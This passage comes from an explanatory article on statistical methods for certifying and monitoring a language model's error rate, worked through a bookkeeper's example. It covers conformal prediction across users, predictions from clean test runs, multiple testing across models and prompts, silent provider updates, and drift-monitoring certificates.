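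Drawing one case per user discards most of the data, and a different draw can give a different threshold. Dunn and colleagues therefore repeat the draw many times and average the results, but they could prove only 80% coverage for a target of 90%. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, proved the full 90% by also assuming that the numbers of cases per user are exchangeable. Their own method, *hierarchical conformal prediction*, uses every case at once. With *K* calibration users, each user gets a weight of 1/(*K* + 1), divided equally among that user's cases. The remaining 1/(*K* + 1) goes to an infinitely high score that represents the new user. A 90% set therefore requires at least nine calibration users.

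They compared the methods in simulations with a target coverage of 80%. With ten calibration groups of two cases each, their method covered 85.5% of new cases. A method by Dunn and colleagues that averages the groups' score distributions covered 76.6%, since its guarantee holds only as the number of groups grows. With 50 groups of five, their method covered 81.3% and Dunn and colleagues' method covered 79.5%.

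All these guarantees hold for a randomly drawn user. Coverage can average 90% when it is 92.6% for 19 users in 20 and 40% for the twentieth. If the new bookkeeper knows she has clients in the trade with unusual tax rules, she can restrict calibration to users who have such clients. Nine such users are enough for a 90% set, and the guarantee then holds for a randomly drawn bookkeeper with such clients.

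### Adding a few cases of her own

The new bookkeeper will want to use the five entries she has graded, but she can't just add them to the pool as a 201st user, because she chose to stop at five, while the other users' case counts were determined in some other way. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, solve this by picking another user at random as a "donor". They remove the donor's cases and treat the new user as if she had the same number of cases as the donor, giving an infinitely high score to those she hasn't graded. Half of her graded cases are used to adapt the score to her, and the other half join the calibration set.

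They tested the method on US census data, predicting the incomes of recent immigrants in one Californian area with the help of 20 other areas. The 90% intervals had the following average widths:

| Cases from the area itself | Average width | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $523,195 | 98.3% |
| 5 | $315,773 | 97.0% |
| 10 | $247,714 | 96.3% |
| 20 | $174,906 | 93.8% |

With 20 cases, the intervals were 67% narrower than those from hierarchical conformal prediction, which does not use the area's own cases. Part of this narrowing came from reducing excess coverage, which fell towards the target. Ordinary conformal prediction within the area, using half the cases to build the score, gave infinitely wide intervals with fewer than 20 cases and intervals averaging $211,223 wide with 20.

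The guarantee holds only for a randomly drawn group, even though the method uses the group's own data. It also assumes that the number of cases in a group is unrelated to what those cases are like. This assumption is false if users stop grading early after seeing several bad results.

### Keeping the guarantee for one user

To guarantee coverage for one user, the threshold has to come from that user's own cases, but other users' data can still improve the score. For numerical data, Dunn and colleagues score each value by its distance from an estimate of the user's average, which they pull towards the averages of other users. The coverage holds for this user, but a 90% set requires at least ten of the user's own cases, however much data other users provide. The minimum is ten instead of nine because their version keeps borderline values.

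*Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas* (Bersson and Hoff, 2022) takes the score from a full Bayesian model of all the groups. Ordinary Bayesian prediction intervals, like the empirical Bayes intervals described earlier, lose coverage for outlying groups. Bersson and Hoff use the model only to rank possible values by plausibility, and they use each group's own data to set how many to keep. The coverage therefore holds for every group even if the model is wrong.

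On the Minnesota radon data, conformal intervals that borrowed information from other counties were narrower than those that didn't in 68.3% of counties. Some outlying counties got wider intervals, so an unusual group loses precision but keeps its coverage. The target coverage was only 67% to 80%, depending on the county, because nearly half of the counties had five or fewer measured homes, too few to support a 90% interval.

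For categories, *Frequentist Prediction Sets for Species Abundance using Indirect Information* (Bersson and Hoff, 2023) uses frequencies alone to predict the species of the next bird that someone will report in a county. Suppose the bookkeeper has ten entries from a new client: four for office supplies, three for travel, two for phone bills and one for software. She wants a 90% prediction set for the category of the next entry before seeing it.

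To test a category, the method counts it as an eleventh entry and adds up the shares of all categories that rank no higher. It leaves the category out if the total is at most 10%. With the client's data alone, a category that hasn't occurred yet, such as insurance, ties with software at one entry each. Together they make up 2 of the 11 entries, or 18%, so insurance stays in, as do the other seven unseen categories. The set therefore contains all twelve categories, which makes it useless.

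Now suppose that for other clients, all eight unseen categories are rarer than software. The method adds these clients' frequencies to the counts when it ranks the categories, so each of the eight ranks below software. The total for insurance is then 1/11, or 9.1%, so it drops out, as do the other seven, and only the four observed categories remain. If the other clients are a poor guide, the set may be larger than necessary, but its coverage is still at least 90%, because the shares come only from this client's entries.

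In simulations with ten observations, borrowing made the sets up to about 80% smaller. That was close to the best case, since the researchers built the borrowed information from the true frequencies. With 100 observations and 150 categories, borrowing made the sets about 15% smaller.

A provider could apply the same principle to the language model's suggestions. It could learn from other customers which categories the model tends to confuse, use that to build a better score, and let each customer set the threshold with her own entries. However, the 90% guarantee would still be an average over the calibration sets she might have drawn. If the bookkeeper wants 95% confidence that her own prediction sets reach 90%, she again needs 29 graded entries, however good the score is.

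## Keeping a certificate valid after it is issued

Suppose the bookkeeper grades 30 drafts, finds no failures and starts sending the model's replies to her clients. Her certificate puts the failure rate at 9.5% or less, but she also wants to know how many bad replies to expect in the coming weeks. The certificate covers only the model she tested, the questions in her log and the failure rule she wrote down, all of which can change.

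### What thirty clean drafts predict

With a uniform prior, *n* clean drafts give the failure rate *p* a Beta(1, *n* + 1) distribution. The next *m* drafts are all good with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, and averaging this over the distribution gives

$$\int_0^1 (n+1)(1-p)^{n}\,(1-p)^{m}\,dp=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 30 clean drafts, the next one is good with probability 31/32, or 97%. The next 30 are all good with probability 31/61, or 51%, and the next 100 with probability 31/131, or 24%. So a second batch as large as her test is about as likely as not to contain a failure. (The prior from the other bookkeepers gives nearly the same figure, 48%.)

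This is compatible with the certificate, which limits the rate of failures but doesn't rule them out. She should expect about three bad replies in the next 100, and nine would still be within the bound. She would need 269 clean drafts to have a 90% chance that the next 30 are all good.

Such predictions require a very large number of tests in safety-critical work. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which software must have a 99% probability of handling 46 future tasks without failure. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs 4,602 tests without a failure. If the assessor states only three probabilities taken from that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to 46,861.

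Under an older rule for software that fails during its test and is then repaired, a cautious assessor still counts the failure and assumes that the repair changed nothing. The bookkeeper would then need 74 drafts, including the one that failed, to predict the next 30 as confidently as she could after 30 drafts with no failures.

### Several models, several prompts

The 5% limit on false passes applies to a single model that she tests once. Suppose she tries five models, each of which fails on 10% of her questions, and plans to use any that passes. Each has a 4.7% chance of answering all 29 test questions correctly. If she draws separate questions for each model, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.953⁵, or 21%.

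She can bring this back below 5% by limiting each model's false-pass risk to 1%. That takes 44 clean drafts per model, and it works even if the models tend to fail on the same questions. But a good model that fails on 2% of her tasks then passes 41% of the time, down from 56% in the 29-draft test.

Choosing a model first and certifying it afterwards usually takes less grading. She could grade ten drafts from each of the five models, pick the best and test only that one on 29 fresh questions, for 79 gradings in all. As with screening by a question bank, this doesn't raise the false-pass risk. The first ten drafts can't count toward the 29, because she chose the model for doing well on them. Even if all five models fail 10% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through its ten drafts without a failure.

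When she revises the instructions, she is also choosing among configurations, and she can try many more revisions in an afternoon. If she reruns the same 29 questions after every revision until all the drafts pass, she learns very little from the clean run. A sentence added to fix one invoice question may help with that question and no other. She could even paste the 29 correct answers into the instructions, and the failure rate on all other questions would stay the same. Dividing the 5% doesn't solve this, because she writes each revision in response to the previous results and can't list the candidates beforehand.

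The remedy is to test on fresh cases. Her log is large enough for 20 separate batches of 29 cases, so she can tune the instructions on one batch for as long as she likes, freeze them, and draw another batch to test them. If the new batch contains a failure, she can use it for further tuning, but then she needs a third batch for the next test.

Each new attempt adds another chance of a false pass. She can keep the total chance below 5%, however many attempts she makes, by allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each one after that. The first three attempts then require 36, 42 and 49 clean drafts.

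### When the model changes

The provider may also change the model without telling her. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose about such changes. All nine offer versioned model names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version. Only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it through several versions of its model.

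The bookkeeper should use a fixed version of the model if her provider offers one, but the provider can still change its own standing instructions, safety filters, document search or request routing. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to check that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. The same model can also behave differently on a chat website and through a programming interface, so she should test it where she will use it.

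A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests that the model had been silently changed, but a single failure could also be due to the model's ordinary randomness.

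A new model that is better on average can still fail on problems the old one solved. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one programming benchmark, each old version had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and its update failed on 10 to 17 of those. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which ones. Larger models may lose fewer, but a higher benchmark score doesn't show that the new model answers the bookkeeper's questions as well as the old one did.

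Changing how the model looks up documents has a similar effect. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced an older keyword search with three newer methods. On 648 financial questions, the keyword search found a relevant passage among its first ten results for 306. One of the newer methods did so for 462, but it failed on 28 of the 306 questions where the keyword search had succeeded. A lost passage doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, but a bookkeeper who improves the search over her tax tables still has a new configuration to test.

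She can check for unannounced changes to the model without grading any answers. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token in its answer, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these probabilities can be used to detect a change as small as one step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds that different hardware or misdirected requests can also alter outputs, so a detected change doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself has changed.

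A simpler check is to rerun the same questions every month and count how often the model switches between answering and refusing. *RADE* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind and notes that it misses changes in the content of the answers. The bookkeeper also needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. In an older study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave inconsistent answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, respectively. Neither check shows whether the drafts have become worse, but she can use either to decide when to grade again.

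### What the old cases are still worth

If the old and new versions of a model give the same answer to a question, both are right or both are wrong. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) bases its method for approving updates on this fact. The failure rate can't change by more than the share of questions on which the answers differ, and only those answers need grading.

This works well for the bookkeeper's expense categories. Suppose she saved the old version's categories for 600 bank entries, and the new version changes 12 of them. The failure rate on the 600 entries has then risen by at most 2 percentage points. She can find the exact change by grading the 12.

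Written replies are harder, because two drafts rarely match word for word. Balachandran excludes open-ended replies that need a judge. Zhou and colleagues, who developed SOLD, found identical answers for at most 10% of the questions in their free-text data. They note that old grades remain useful if the user graded each version's answer separately, instead of recording only which was better. The bookkeeper would have to grade nearly all the new drafts, but she already has the correct answers written down, so each draft takes one minute instead of ten. Grading 29 drafts would take about half an hour instead of almost five hours.

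Passing the old questions again is weaker evidence than passing fresh ones. If the model always fails on one kind of question that makes up 10% of the bookkeeper's work, there is a 4.7% chance that her first 29 questions include none of that kind. In that case, every later version with the same fault will pass those questions too. With 29 fresh questions each time, the chance of missing the fault twice in a row is only 0.2%. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of old cases and a fresh set. The bookkeeper can use the old questions to spot new failures quickly, but the certificate should be based on 29 fresh ones.

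She should compare each version with her 10% limit as well as with the previous version. If she accepts every update that is at most 2 points worse than the last, five updates can add 10 points to the failure rate. Balachandran controls errors over a series of updates by dividing one error allowance among them, much as the bookkeeper does with repeated attempts.

### When the clients' questions change

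The model can stay the same while her work changes. She can often detect this without grading any answers, by sorting the new questions in her log into the groups she used for the test. Suppose 20% of her questions were hard when she tested, and 20 of this month's 50 questions are hard. If the mix had not changed, she would see 20 or more hard questions in fewer than one month in a thousand.

Suppose the model fails on 1% of routine questions and 26% of hard ones. If hard questions grow from 20% to 40% of the user's work, the overall failure rate rises from 6% to 11%. Her upper bound rises too. Suppose it was 9.8%, based on a clean run of 23 routine and 6 hard drafts. With only six clean hard drafts, the failure rate on hard questions could still be as high as 39%. Under the new mix, the overall rate could then be 15.7% even if the model never failed on routine questions, so she needs more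 hard drafts before she can certify that mix.

Other warning signs are new clients, a new language, longer questions and more refusals. But *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) points out that automatic drift detectors can miss real changes or raise too many alarms. Some changes also don't show up in the questions. When a tax rate changes on 1 January, clients ask the same questions as before, but last year's correct answer is now wrong.

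### A few random grades each month

She has to keep grading to notice such changes. If she grades five randomly chosen drafts each month and the failure rate has risen to 15%, she has a 56% chance of seeing a failure in the first month and a 91% chance within three. A single failure shouldn't end the certificate, though, because even a model that fails on only 2% of tasks has a 70% chance of at least one failure in a year of such checks.

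A workable rule is to stop relying on the model once two of the last 30 graded drafts have failed. At any given check, the probability of meeting this condition is 95% for a model that has been failing 15% of the time and 12% for one that has been failing 2% of the time. She will still be slow to notice a recent change, because the last 30 drafts cover six months. After a known change, such as a new tax year, she should test the model immediately.

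These monthly grades work as an alarm and don't renew the certificate. If she issued a new one whenever the last 30 drafts were clean, she would again give a bad model many chances to pass. Lamaakal and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. Their *risk certificate* puts an upper bound on the failure rate in each recent window of work, and with 95% confidence all the bounds hold at once, however many windows there are. The user must draw the graded cases at random from the window but may decide along the way how many to grade. For window number *t*, the bound is

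$$U_t=\hat R_t+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\,\delta_t}},\qquad \delta_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2}$$

where *R̂*ₜ is the share of failures among the *n* graded cases and *δ* is 5%. The allowances *δ*ₜ add up to *δ*, which is why the guarantee covers every window.

A small user would need many clean drafts to get a low bound. After 30 clean drafts in the first window, the bound is 42%. Reaching the 20% limit that Lamaakal and colleagues used in their experiments takes 180 clean drafts in the first window and 251 in the twelfth. Reaching the bookkeeper's limit of 10% would take 878 in the first window. These numbers are large largely because the method allows stopping at any point and uses a general inequality that doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare.

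She can do much better by fixing the number in advance and using exact probabilities. If she divides the 5% equally among twelve monthly windows of 50 drafts each, she must check 29 drafts every month and find none bad to show that at most five of the 50 are bad. That is still more than half of the drafts, so she can't maintain a continuous guarantee unless she has far more time.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested their system on three streams of images, not on language models. It handed cases to people whenever the bound exceeded the limit, and could then retrain the model or return to an earlier version. The failure rate was above the limit at 0, 1 and 0 time steps in the three streams, compared with 46, 63 and 52 for a system that only raised alarms. The bookkeeper could do the same by checking every draft herself until the model passes a new test.

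### Events that end a certificate

Zhao recommends light monitoring between full tests, with a new test after any material change. For the bookkeeper, a certificate ends when one of the following happens:

- The provider changes the model version, or a monthly check shows that its behaviour has changed.
- She changes her instructions, the settings, the tools or the documents the model can look up.
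- Her clients start asking a new kind of question, or the mix moves so far that the upper bound exceeds 10%.
- The correct answers change, for example at the start of a tax year.
- She changes the failure rule or her tolerance.
- Two of the last 30 randomly graded drafts are bad.
- The review date that she wrote into the certificate arrives.
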